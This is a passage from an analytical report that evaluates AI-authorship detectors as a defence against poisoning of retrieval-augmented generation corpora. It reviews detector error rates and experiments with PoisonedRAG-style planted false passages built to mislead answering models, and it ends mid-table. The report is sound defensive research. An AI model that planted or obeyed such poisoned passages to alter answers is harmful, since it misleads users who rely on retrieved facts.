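| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 output | 31% | 49–75% |

These figures make all four detectors look somewhat better than they are, because Jabarian and Imas used the test texts to choose a separate threshold for each kind of text. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. An operator with a mixed corpus has to choose thresholds without knowing which texts are machine-written.

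When a detector has a "mixed" category, its false positive rate also depends on whether that label counts as a detection. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays from before ChatGPT. Both had very low false positive rates when only the label "AI" counted. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and less confident verdicts also counted, and Pangram's rose considerably when "mixed" counted.

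*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on fully machine-written English texts from RAID. For detectors that anyone can run on their own machines, it set thresholds to give a 1% false positive rate on sample human texts. The open version of Pangram flagged 72% of the machine-written texts, and Binoculars flagged 73%. The paper's miss rates on the same texts imply that the commercial Pangram 4, using its own labels, flagged about 87%. The company reports much better results for an earlier version in *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), with a miss rate of 0.93% on a random sample of 66,855 RAID texts. A newer model should not do worse on the same material, so the two samples probably differ in their mix of generators or in how many altered texts they contain.

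However, RAID's machine-written texts come largely from 2023 generators, and Binoculars performs very differently on newer ones. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) compared 15 detectors on web pages rewritten by models ranging from GPT-3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT both had an AUROC of about 98%. Their system for classifying whole websites combines the Binoculars scores of 15 pages per site, and it missed only 1.5% of the machine-written sites.

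They then repeated the test with generators released in 2026. The system missed every site written by GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or Kimi K3, but still caught most or all of the sites from MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Pages from Wix's automatic website builder also became harder for Binoculars to detect after Wix overhauled the software in September 2026. Their median Binoculars score rose from 0.86 in 2025 to 0.97, which is in the human range. On a sample of 660 new Wix posts and 660 pages from 2014, any single Binoculars threshold misclassified at least 37.5%. Pangram classified all 1,320 correctly.

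Zero-shot detectors no longer work on the strongest new generators, at least with the older scoring models that Binoculars uses. Working on new generators without retraining was supposed to be their main advantage. A trained classifier can keep up if its developers keep adding examples from new generators, and Pangram's release notes list such updates. An operator who wants a detector for current models therefore has to pay for a vendor's detector or a general-purpose model. He and Govindan estimate that classifying 100,000 websites costs about $300 with Binoculars and more than $100,000 with Pangram. Scoring the 21 million Wikipedia passages in the original RAG experiments would cost about $1 million at the price The Decoder gives for Pangram 4, five cents per 100 words.

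### Why short passages are hard

Each token provides only a little evidence about authorship. Masrour (2025), in *Why does Pangram have a minimum word count?*, gives the example of "delve", which in Pangram's data appears nearly 15 times as often in AI writing as in human writing. People use the word too, so a detector needs the surrounding sentences to tell whether a person or an AI wrote it.

An illustrative calculation shows how much length matters. Suppose a detector scores each token and averages the results. Machine-written tokens score 0.3 higher than human ones on average, the scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 2, and the tokens are independent. The average over *n* tokens then has a standard deviation of 2/√*n*. To keep the false positive rate at 1%, the threshold must be 2.33 of these standard deviations above the human mean. The detection rate is

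Φ(0.3 × √*n*/2 − 2.33)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. This gives about 8% at 40 tokens, 27% at 130 and 75% at 400. A 100-word English passage has roughly 130 tokens, so on these assumptions the detector would miss nearly three-quarters of machine-written passages of the usual size.

Tokens in real text are not independent, since a whole stock phrase provides hardly more evidence than its first word or two. If three tokens carry only as much information as one independent token, the detection rate at 130 tokens falls from 27% to about 9%. The size of the difference between human and machine text matters even more. Reaching 80% detection takes about 450 tokens when the difference is 0.3, but four times as many if a better generator halves it. If the difference vanishes, extra length doesn't help, which may be why Binoculars still failed on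 the newest generators when 15 pages per site were combined.

In measured results, detection depends on length in the same way, though the rates vary. He and Govindan cite a dataset on which Binoculars missed 4% of machine-written texts at 256 tokens and 20% at 128, much lower miss rates than in the illustration. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) reports worse results. It tested three zero-shot detectors on three text collections and two generators, at lengths from 10 to 200 tokens, and no detector reached a detection rate of 80% at any length.

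A threshold chosen on long texts also gives the wrong false positive rate on short ones. In the illustration, the average varies twice as much at 100 tokens as at 400, so a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the human mean at 400 tokens is only 1.16 above it at 100, and the false positive rate rises from 1% to 12.2%. *How Short Is Too Short?* derives the same figure and shows that with real detectors the rate can either rise or fall on shorter texts. With a threshold set for 5% false positives at 200 tokens, Binoculars wrongly flagged 29% of human texts at 10 tokens, but average log-likelihood flagged only 1%. The first few tokens of any text are hard to predict because little precedes them, which probably makes very short texts score as more human on log-likelihood. Setting a separate threshold for each length kept the rate at 5% on average.

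Ten tokens is much shorter than a normal passage, but Visokay and colleagues found a milder version of the problem on web pages from before 2022. Binoculars flagged 6.9% of English pages with 500 to 900 characters, a range that includes most 100-word passages, and 1.3% of pages with 1,800 or more. The open version of Pangram showed no such trend, flagging 3.7% of the short pages, 2.2% of the medium ones and 5.9% of the long ones. An operator who expected the nominal 1% false-alarm rate would get several times that rate on passages.

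Vendors set minimum lengths for the same reason. Pangram required 50 words in May 2025. Version 3.1 required 75, according to *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026), and Pangram lowered the minimum back to 50 in version 3.2, citing better results on short social-media posts. The detector will return an answer at these lengths, but it works best on more than 100 words of complete sentences, according to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026).

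Some poisoned passages are shorter than Pangram's 50-word minimum. The PoisonedRAG passage about OpenAI's chief executive, for example, has 47 words. Jabarian and Imas did test texts of fewer than 50 words and found that Pangram remained largely accurate, while GPTZero and OriginalityAI were unsuitable at that length. An operator can score whole documents before splitting them into passages, but this doesn't help when the attacker's whole document is that short.

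### Other languages and subjects

Most published accuracy figures are for English. Visokay and colleagues found that the open version of Pangram flagged 36% of machine-written texts in eight other languages, and Pangram 4 flagged 71%. Binoculars did so badly that they didn't use it outside English.

*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) examined detection in Kazakh, for which institutions have few specialised tools. It tested five publicly available classifiers, including the HC3 detector. One of the other four flagged 81% of human passages and had an AUROC of 29%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The classifiers still performed poorly when their thresholds were reset to give 1% false positives on a sample of Kazakh text. None flagged more than 1.3% of the machine-written passages in the test, and four flagged between 1.6% and 2.5% of the human passages. A flag from any of those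 four was therefore slight evidence that a person wrote the passage. Zero-shot detectors with thresholds set on Kazakh text kept their false positive rates between 0.6% and 1.4%, but missed much of the machine-written text.

Subject matter can cause similar errors within English. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested Pangram 4 on mathematical proofs. Pangram's own labels were correct for only 32% of the machine-written proofs when the input was text extracted from a PDF. Resetting the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1% raised this to 66%. Corporate and scientific collections contain many PDFs, and their equations, tables and broken lines are unlike the continuous prose on which detectors do best. Masrour and colleagues themselves warn of more false positives on bullet-point lists, technical manuals, templates and dense equations, though they report a rate of only 0.01% on Amazon's cloud documentation.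 Their highest rate is 0.49%, for poetry.

Perplexity-based detectors also misclassify famous texts as machine-written, because their scoring models processed these texts so often in training that they can predict the wording. For example, the system from He and Govindan classified a website that hosts the Bible as machine-written. Famous texts are also likely to be in a reference corpus.

### Writers whom detectors flag more often

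Detectors wrongly flag some human writers more often than others. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that several detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of 91 English essays by non-native speakers, but few essays by American schoolchildren. This is probably because people writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and more common phrasing, which lowers perplexity, so detectors that rely on predictability can mistake their writing for a machine's.

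Later detectors do much better on the same essays. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 flagged none of the 91. With zero errors in 91 texts, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. The essays have also been public for years, and Pangram's developer cautions against relying on public benchmarks because developers can easily train on them. The company also reports a false positive rate of 0.17% for academic writing put through Google Translate, against 0.02% for other academic writing in English. There were 600 translated texts, so the higher rate reflects a single error.

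There is less evidence about other groups. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* studied whether a detector mistakes autistic people's writing for a machine's, but it used a classifier that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2. Its results can't be applied to current detectors, which use different training data and make different errors. A detector can also have a low false positive rate on average but a high one for a particular group. If 5% of a company's documents come from staff whose writing a detector wrongly flags 10% of the time, and it wrongly flags the rest 0.1% of the time, the overall false positive rate is about 0.6%, but those staff account for more than four-fifths of the wrongly flagged documents.

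## Tests of authorship detectors inside retrieval systems

The accuracy figures above come from reviews, essays, web pages and other texts that nobody had planted in a retrieval system. A poisoned passage has to match a question closely enough for the retriever to return it, and it then competes with legitimate passages on the same subject. Few researchers have tested an authorship detector under those conditions, and those few have mostly trained a classifier on text very similar to what it later had to detect.

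### Training on the attacker's own output

*On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023) proposed the defence and contains its first test. Yikang Pan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write fake documents in four ways: answering a question with no instruction to lie, so that any falsehood was accidental; writing in support of a false answer that the researchers supplied; revising a real article to fit the false answer with as few changes as possible; and restating the false answer ten times in different words. The researchers planted one document for each of 1,500 queries from Natural Questions. Split into 100-word passages, the documents never made up more than 0.02% of a corpus of 21 million passages.

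The restated answers still lowered accuracy a lot. The most accurate of the four question-answering systems answered 49.7% of the questions correctly with a clean corpus and 30.5% with the restated answers added. A system that searched by keyword fell from 28.2% to 3.5%. Restated answers repeat the question's words, and the keyword search returned at least one fake passage in its top ten for 97% of the questions.

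Pan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa classifier to find the fakes by separating model-written passages from human ones. They took the ten highest-ranked passages for each question, trained on 12,000 of them and tested on the other 3,000. This is in-domain training, because the training and test passages come from the same generator, instructions and set of questions. For comparison, they trained a second classifier out-of-domain, on an existing collection of Wikipedia text and GPT-3's imitations of it. They chose this collection to match the test passages in genre, topic and length.

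| How GPT-3.5 produced the document | Right answers after planting | AUROC, in-domain | AUROC, out-of-domain | Implied detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered without being told to lie | 47.4% | Not tested | Not tested | – |
| Wrote in support of a false answer | 42.3% | 99.7% | 64.8% | 94% in-domain, 4% out |
| Revised a human article | 42.8% | 91.4% | 50.7% | 35% in-domain, 1% out |
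| Restated the false answer ten times | 30.5% | 99.8% | 52.6% | 96% in-domain, 1% out |

The paper gives only the AUROC. The last column converts it into a detection rate, assuming that both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is then δ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC), and the detection rate at 1% false positives is Φ(δ − 2.33). Real scores won't fit this exactly, but the conversion shows that a detector with an AUROC of 65% catches few fakes if the operator can tolerate few false alarms. At an AUROC of 51% or 53%, the detector flags fakes about as often as it flags human text.

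The drop has several possible causes, and the experiment can't separate them. The out-of-domain classifier was trained only on encyclopedic prose, written by a different generator under different instructions. A document that states one fact ten times, as a numbered list in the paper's example, looks nothing like an encyclopedia entry. The in-domain classifier could have learned to recognize the list rather than machine writing. A defender has the same difficulty whatever the cause, because the attacker chooses the generator, the instructions and the format, and can change any of them quickly. The in-domain scores show how well a filter works against an attacker whose output the defender has already collected. Anybody could have trained a classifier on CopyCop's 19,000 articles once investigators had found them, but a defender has no such examples to train on before the first attack of a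 new kind.

Current commercial detectors should generalise better than the out-of-domain classifier did. Their developers train them on text from many generators, and in the 2025 audit described earlier the best of them caught nearly everything that four recent models wrote. The generator that Pan and colleagues used is also long out of date. Their warning still applies, though, that a high score on familiar text is weak evidence of how a detector will perform on unfamiliar text.

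People did no better than the out-of-domain classifier. Three college students asked to tell 50 fake documents from 50 Wikipedia passages were right 57% of the time, although they improved with practice. Pan and colleagues also tried two other defences and measured how often the system then answered correctly. Splitting the retrieved passages among five copies of the answering model and taking a vote raised the number of correct answers by 11% to 23%. They report no such figure for the detector, so the paper doesn't show whether removing the flagged passages would have improved the answers.

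### The same classifier as a rival method

An authorship classifier performed much better in *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a different way to detect poisoning. Its method ignores the wording of passages and examines the answering model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt. It compares these with activations from labelled examples of correct and poisoned responses. The paper tested five rival methods, including the RoBERTa classifier from Pan and colleagues. The poison came from the PoisonedRAG attack, and Llama3-8B answered the questions.

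| Question set | Classifier: poisoned responses caught | Classifier: correct responses flagged | Likelihood ratio | RevPRAG: caught / flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 97.7% | 6.3% | 16 | 98.6% / 0.9% | 110 |
| HotpotQA | 95.6% | 1.8% | 53 | 97.3% / 1.7% | 57 |
| MS MARCO | 94.6% | 7.0% | 14 | 97.8% / 1.1% | 89 |

Each likelihood ratio is the first percentage divided by the second. On HotpotQA the classifier does almost as well as RevPRAG, and even a ratio of 14 would be useful to an operator. These are the most encouraging published figures for the proposal, but they need careful interpretation.

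In *RevPRAG*, Tan and colleagues describe the classifier as distinguishing accurate documents from ones that contradict the facts, but Pan and colleagues built it to distinguish model-written documents from human-written ones. Both descriptions fit this test equally well, because a language model wrote all the false text and people wrote the passages it was compared with. The descriptions no longer agree when a person plants a false document, as Thomas Germain did, or a model writes an accurate one. A reader who relied on the description in *RevPRAG* would expect the classifier to detect false documents regardless of who wrote them, which it was not designed to do.

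The scores also resemble Pan and colleagues' in-domain results, not their out-of-domain ones, which suggests that the classifier was trained on PoisonedRAG passages before the test. A classifier could recognize these passages by their openings as well as their authorship, because each begins with the target question or a string derived from it, while encyclopedia passages rarely begin with a question.

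The percentages are for whole responses rather than individual passages, which may further overstate the classifier's accuracy. By default the attack plants five passages per question and the system retrieves five, so the classifier can have five chances to detect a poisoned response. If one flagged passage were enough to flag the response, and the classifier's errors were independent, it would need to detect only 53% of poisoned passages to catch 97.7% of poisoned responses. Under the same assumptions, flagging 6.3% of correct responses would correspond to flagging 1.3% of legitimate passages. An attack that planted a single passage, as CorruptRAG does, would give the classifier only one chance.

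The kind of poison matters at least as much. Kumar and colleagues trained a BERT classifier, an older relative of RoBERTa, to tell poisoned passages from the correct ones they imitate. On Natural Questions, it caught between 22% and 23% of the poison, with an AUROC of about 69%. Their other figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 4% of the correct passages. They attribute the low detection rate to the poison, much of which subtly rewrites the original while keeping its vocabulary and style. On BEIR, a mixed collection of search benchmarks, the classifier caught nearly half of the poison but wrongly flagged about a quarter of the correct passages. These results don't directly measure an authorship detector, because the classifier looked for poison rather than machine authorship. But its task was easier in one respect, since it could use any difference in the text, and it still missed most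 of the rewrites.

### Ten rounds of machine text entering a corpus

The most detailed experiment concerns unintended contamination, in which people post a language model's answers online, a crawler collects them, and another system retrieves them. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) simulated ten rounds of this in *LLM-Generated Text May Harm Your Retrieval!* They started with the 21 million Wikipedia passages from December 2018 and 800 questions, 200 from each of four question sets. In each round, the system retrieved the 100 best passages for each question, an authorship detector removed those it classified as machine-written, and the answering model received the five best that remained. Three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o-mini) then each wrote a new passage of about 100 words for every question, and the researchers added these passages to the corpus.

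The models wrote the new passages in one of four ways, chosen at random: from the question alone, from the question and the retrieved passages, by rewriting a retrieved passage, or by rewriting one to suit the question. Later passages therefore drew on earlier machine-written ones.

The main detector was HC3, the early classifier described in the last section. It suits the task because it can score a question and a passage together. Huang and colleagues used it as released, with ordinary fine-tuning on retrieval data, and with their own training method, RAD. The first four columns of figures give the share of replies that contain the right answer, averaged over the question sets and the models.

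| Filter | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Human share of top 20 in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | 63.4% | 62.3% | 60.4% | 16.3% |
| HC3 as released | 62.4% | 61.7% | 60.6% | 59.5% | 56.4% |
| HC3, ordinary fine-tuning | 64.1% | 63.4% | 62.6% | 61.1% | 73.7% |
| HC3, RAD training | 64.2% | 63.9% | 63.8% | 63.4% | 96.7% |

In round 1 the corpus contained no machine-written text, so every flag was a mistake. HC3 as released flagged about 7% of the retrieved human passages. The system had 100 candidates to fill five places, but some of the discarded passages held the answer, so the share of questions with the answer somewhere in the top five fell from 65.6% to 63.6%.

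In every round that the researchers report in detail, the system gave fewer right answers with the released version of HC3 than with no filter. By round 10 the gap was only 0.9 points, or about 22 of 2,400 replies, which could be chance. An operator who judged the filter only by how much machine-written text it removed would have thought it a success, because the human-written share of the search results was by then more than three times as high as without a filter.

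HC3 dates from 2023, and a 7% false positive rate is far higher than that of the best commercial detectors on English prose today. The result measures the harm false positives cause, not how often a current detector produces them.

Without a filter, the human share collapses even though nine rounds add only 21,600 passages, about 0.1% of the corpus. The additions all concern the 800 test questions, so by round 10 each question has 27 machine-written passages aimed at it, more than enough to fill the top 20. Retrievers also tend to rank machine-written text above human text on the same subject, according to earlier studies that Huang and colleagues cite. An attacker who plants passages for chosen questions benefits from both effects.

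In round 2, without a filter, the share of questions with the answer in the top five passages rose from 65.6% to 67.1%, because some of the machine-written text supplied facts that the retriever had not found in Wikipedia. Accuracy still fell because other new passages contained errors. Huang and colleagues accept that their filter discards true passages along with false ones, and suggest that a later version might check the facts and keep accurate machine-written text as optional reading for the user.

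### Why more training data made the detector worse

Ordinary fine-tuning on 30,000 human passages and 30,000 that Llama 3.1 8B had written from a question alone cut HC3's false positive rate to about 0.2%. The classifier did well in the early rounds but worse in later ones, because the later passages were produced differently from those it had trained on. When a model writes from retrieved passages that are partly human and partly machine-written, its output looks less like typical machine text. Huang and colleagues measured this with the average log-likelihood described in the last section. Machine-written passages from round 2 were clearly more predictable than human ones, but the two distributions moved closer together with each further round.

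RAD reproduces this process before training. Llama writes a first batch of passages for the training questions, in all four ways, from human sources. The researchers add this batch to the corpus and run the searches again, so the results mix human and machine-written text. Llama writes a second batch from these results, and only the second batch serves as the machine-written half of the training data. The total stays at 60,000 passages.

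Huang and colleagues also trained versions of the classifier on the first batch and on a third. The detection rates below are for the hardest passages in the experiment, those that models wrote from retrieved text in round 10.

| Machine-written training text | False positive rate | Detection rate, round 10 | Right answers, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the question alone | 0.2% | 86.0% | 61.1% |
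| First batch | 0.2% | 88.4% | 61.5% |
| Second batch (RAD) | 0.3% | 96.6% | 63.4% |
| Third batch | 6.2% | 96.8% | 61.7% |

Going from the second batch to the third raised the detection rate by only 0.2 points but increased the false positive rate twentyfold. Much of the text labelled "machine" in the third batch is so similar to human writing that the classifier can fit the labels only by moving its decision boundary into the range of human writing. It then also rejects human-written passages, at nearly the rate seen with the original HC3, and most of the gain in correct answers disappears. Developers who want to catch the most human-like machine text will face the same trade-off in any corpus.

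The method also helped Fast-DetectGPT and MPU, a classifier designed for short texts. After RAD training, human passages made up 93.5% and 92.7% of their top 20 in round 10, respectively. These shares can mislead because they leave out the human passages that the filter discarded. With 100 candidates, a filter could discard many human passages and still leave 20 good ones, and Fast-DetectGPT probably did. Huang and colleagues fitted one normal curve to its scores for human text and another to its scores for machine text, and flagged a passage when the machine curve was higher at its score. With the averages and spreads that they report for RAD, this rule would flag about 24% of human passages if the curves fit well. The system still answered 63.0% of the questions correctly in round 10, so the losses did little harm when the retriever had many spare candidates, but a company wiki with three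 relevant passages on a subject would have no spares.

None of this contamination was an attack, because the models were told to write a background document or a faithful rewrite, never a false answer. Nine rounds of it lowered the unfiltered system's accuracy by four percentage points, while PoisonedRAG changed nearly all the answers it targeted. The experiment shows that a suitably trained detector can keep machine-written text out of the search results, but not whether it would catch passages designed to evade it or help against poison in particular. For an operator looking for poison, most of the 97% of passages that the RAD-trained detector catches are false alarms, since they weren't written to mislead and many of them are true.

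### Corpora without legitimate machine-written text

All three experiments share a flaw that favours the detector. HotpotQA, MS MARCO and the December 2018 version of Wikipedia all predate ChatGPT, and the researchers treat the original passages as entirely human-written. This makes *b*, the first section's symbol for the machine-written share of legitimate passages, zero. The factor (*a* − *b*) is then as large as it can be for a given attack, and every machine-written passage the detector flags is one the experimenters added.

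*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) defines a false positive as a benign text that the detector classifies as poisoned, which is the error an operator cares about. For an authorship detector, these false positives include every honest machine-written page that it correctly identifies as machine-written. The resulting rate equals the detector's ordinary false positive rate (the share of human-written texts it labels machine-written) in a corpus from 2018, but can be many times higher in a newer one.

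A flag is much weaker evidence of poisoning when some of the legitimate passages are also machine-written. *RevPRAG* reports a detection rate of 95.6% and a false positive rate of 1.8% on HotpotQA. Taken at face value as rates for passages, these give a likelihood ratio of 53. If models had written one in ten of the legitimate passages, the same detector would flag 0.1 × 95.6% + 0.9 × 1.8% of them, or 11.2%, and the likelihood ratio would drop below 9. Making the detector more accurate would hardly help, because most of its flags on legitimate passages would be correct judgements about authorship. A detector that made no errors would still flag 10% of the legitimate passages, giving a ratio of 10.

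Researchers still use the old corpora. *When Context Bites* (August 2026) retrieves five passages per question from the 2018 Wikipedia and builds its poisoned cases by replacing two of them with PoisonedRAG passages. Its proposed detector examines how the answering model distributes its attention among the retrieved documents, so the age of the corpus affects it less than it would an authorship detector. But an authorship classifier compared with it on this test would again look better than it should.

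The human and machine-written passages in these tests probably differ in other ways that a trained classifier can use. The Wikipedia passages are 100-word pieces cut from longer articles, and many begin or end mid-sentence, while a model writing a 100-word document starts at the beginning of a sentence. In the training data of Huang and colleagues, the human passages also average 145 tokens and the machine-written ones about 122. A classifier could separate many of the passages by these two clues alone, without using style. Both clues are weaker in a working system, where the software cuts all documents the same way.

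A better test would add accurate passages written by a model, with the same length as the poison and cut the same way, and count any flag on them as an error. Pan and colleagues had something close to this in the documents that GPT-3.5 wrote without an instruction to lie, but those were the only kind they did not run the detector on. If a detector flagged accurate and false passages from the same model equally often, it would be detecting only authorship. I would expect this result, since the detector was built to recognise only authorship, but nobody measured it in these experiments.

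### Missing: a current detector at a fixed error rate

An operator who wanted to install a detector today would want to know what share of poisoned passages a current product flags when its threshold lets it flag, say, 1% of human passages. A limited search of research preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no such test, though one may exist. Results on short reviews suggest that a commercial classifier would probably catch most unaltered passages of GPT-4 prose. That is an extrapolation, and it may not hold because many PoisonedRAG passages are shorter than those reviews and the copied question at the front is not machine-written.

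*GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) reports the closest published result, which is discouraging but hard to interpret. It tests attacks on systems that turn their documents into a network of people, things and relations before searching it, and checks whether perplexity can be used to detect the poisoned text. For poison written by GPT-4o, the AUROC was 53%, close to guessing. For poison from a Llama model, it was 68%, and catching 80% of the poison meant flagging 60% of the clean text, a likelihood ratio of 1.3. However, the paper assumes that machine-written text has higher perplexity than human text, while most authorship detectors assume the opposite. It also names cl100k_base as the scoring model, but that is a tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens without assigning them probabilities, so it is unclear what the scores measured. For these reasons, the result doesn't show how well Binoculars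 or Pangram would work.

Larger comparisons of defences have mostly tested other methods. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for tracing the passages behind a wrong answer and compares it with eight others, six of them in the main experiments. None of those six is an authorship detector. One is a gibberish filter, which flags a passage only if it is more surprising than every one of 1,000 legitimate passages.

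When researchers fix the false positive rate, they use ordinary documents. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) sets nine versions of authorship detectors to flag 1% of human documents and then alters the documents. Adding invisible zero-width characters to human text raised the share flagged by Binoculars from 1% to 62%, and the share flagged by average log-likelihood to 98%. Text copied from web pages sometimes contains these characters, so an operator would have to remove them before scoring documents. Otherwise, the threshold would not hold the false positive rate at 1%.

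The false positive rate matters so much because poisoned documents are rare. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), which proposes another kind of poison detector, warns that when attacks are rare, false alerts outnumber true detections unless the false positive rate is extremely low. PoisonedRAG plants five passages per question among the 2,681,468 legitimate texts of the Natural Questions corpus. If a filter scanned the whole corpus with a false positive rate of 6.3%, the classifier's rate in *RevPRAG*, it would flag about 169,000 legitimate texts along with the five poisoned ones. At 0.5%, the rate Pangram achieved on short reviews, it would still flag about 13,400. A flag is much more likely to be correct among the five passages retrieved for a question under attack, since all five may be poisoned, but the operator doesn't know which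 questions are under attack.

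## False alarms when legitimate documents are machine-written

Unlike the corpora in these experiments, the web today contains plenty of machine-written text from plumbers, clinics, newspapers and hobbyists who aren't trying to mislead a retrieval system. The argument's third premise is that legitimate passages are seldom machine-written, so whether it holds depends on the corpus and its date.

### Human text misread and machine text recognised

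A detector can raise a false alarm about poisoning by mistaking a person's writing for a model's, or by correctly flagging a machine-written passage that is harmless, such as a museum page about opening hours. Better detectors reduce only the first kind of false alarm.

Those mistakes have already become much rarer. Visokay and colleagues found that the open version of Pangram flagged 4.5% of English web pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages from that period that mixed English with another language. Nearly every flag on pages that old had to be an error. The errors clustered by site, which suggests that page templates triggered many of them. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages, or 0.01%. Error rates are higher than average for some human writers, and free detectors can do far worse. HC3, for example, flagged about 7% of human passages in the ten-round simulation.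 But an operator who pays for a good detector can expect few mistakes about ordinary English web pages.

A detector that catches more machine-written text also raises more false alarms, because it flags more of the legitimate documents that are machine-written.

As machine-written text spreads, a larger share of false alarms comes from legitimate machine-written documents rather than misclassified human-written ones. He and Govindan give the example of a web on which 5% of sites are mostly machine-written. A detector that catches all of these sites but wrongly flags 1% of the others would misjudge authorship in about one of every six flags. If the machine-written share were 24%, the same detector would misjudge authorship in about one of every 32 flags. A flag would then be stronger evidence that a model wrote the text, but weaker evidence that an attacker planted it.

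### How much of the web is machine-written

Estimating the machine-written share of a large collection takes more than counting flags, because the count includes human pages flagged by mistake and leaves out machine-written pages that the detector missed. If the true share is *b*, a detector with detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f* flags a fraction *r* = *bd* + (1 − *b*)*f* of the pages. Solving for *b* gives

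*b* = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Suppose a detector catches 72% of machine-written pages, wrongly flags 4.5% of human-written ones, and flags 20% of the pages in a collection. Correcting for both error rates gives an estimate that about 23% of the collection is machine-written.

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They used the snapshots from before 2022 to estimate a false positive rate for each kind of page, and collections of labelled text to estimate detection rates. Then they weighted the results to match the whole archive.

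They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was lowest, at 11.6%, on the most central domains (those that other well-linked sites link to most), such as WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. It was 27.5% on the least central domains, which include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The gap between languages was about as large, with 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English.

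The narrow interval probably understates the uncertainty. The statistical model combines two detectors, but its estimates imply that one of them, Binoculars, hardly distinguished machine-written web pages from human ones. The result therefore depends mostly on the open version of Pangram, and on the assumption that it detects machine-written text about as well on the web as in the labelled collections. If it misses more of the text from the newest language models, the true share is higher than 24%.

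Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used the same archive and the same open detector but arrived at much lower figures. Pew Research Center drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 snapshots. By the account in Pew Research Center's *Weekly Roundup*, one in ten of the pages from July 2026 showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. The two surveys also differ by type of domain, although they put the types in the same order:

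| Domain | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026, all languages | Pew Research Center, first half of 2026, English |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Pew reports the share of pages that the detector flagged for significant signs of AI involvement, without correcting for the detector's errors. Before ChatGPT it flagged about 1% of pages, far fewer than the 4.5% in Visokay and colleagues' survey, so Pew must have used a stricter threshold. A stricter threshold also misses more machine-written text. Both surveys can be right about English pages only if Pew's threshold catches about 28% of the pages that Visokay and colleagues count. That is possible if many of those pages are human text with some AI editing, but neither survey shows whether they are. Pew cautions that detectors sometimes misclassify individual documents.

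The age of the pages matters even more than the threshold. Common Crawl's snapshots contain many pages that people wrote years ago. According to The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026), Pew found signs of AI involvement in 35% of pages published after the release of ChatGPT, but in 9.6% when older pages were included. An operator who adds new pages every day should expect a share closer to 35%. The type of publisher also makes a large difference. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles published by American newspapers in the summer of 2025, which found AI use in roughly 9%.

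None of these percentages is exactly the *b* in the earlier formulas, which is a share of passages. If a model wrote one 100-word paragraph of a 500-word page and a person wrote the rest, the page counts as containing AI-generated text, but a retrieval system cuts it into five passages, of which only one is machine-written. A page that a person wrote and a model polished may contain no wholly machine-written passages. So 24% is probably too high an estimate of the share of passages that are wholly machine-written. But a detector may also flag polished passages, so it could still flag close to 24% of legitimate passages.

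The surveys also count pages regardless of who published them or why. In a Common Crawl sample, He and Govindan found that 79.6% of sites with mostly machine-written text had a clear financial motive, against 59.9% of other sites. Many of the mostly machine-written sites belonged to service businesses, including heating contractors, restoration firms and behavioural health clinics. Others had far less respectable publishers, including one owner who ran 18 sites with more than 290,000 posts between them, each site crediting all its articles to a single invented author. Such pages are legitimate in the sense used here if their owner wants advertising money and has no interest in changing a system's answers. An operator may be glad to remove them anyway because of their low quality, but flagging them as poisoned is still a false alarm.

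### What search engines retrieve and cite

The share of machine-written text among retrieved passages can differ from the share in the whole corpus. Three studies measured it in the pages that working search products return or cite.

In 2025, He and Govindan searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 how-to articles from wikiHow. Of the sites in the results that they could classify, 13.6% were mostly machine-written. At least one such site appeared in the top 10 results for 43.8% of the queries, and in the top 20 for 63.5%. These are lower bounds, because they could classify only 18,169 of the 59,046 sites and their detector misses text from the newest models. Bing ranked the machine-written sites only slightly lower than the others, with a median position of 12 compared with 11.

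For Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, the object of study was the sources that AI search tools cite. They put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through the same web pages that ordinary users see. They managed to extract the text of 19,154 cited sources and ran Pangram on each. It labelled about 16% as AI-generated. The tools differed a great deal:

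| Search tool | Share of cited sources that Pangram labelled as AI-generated |
|---|---|
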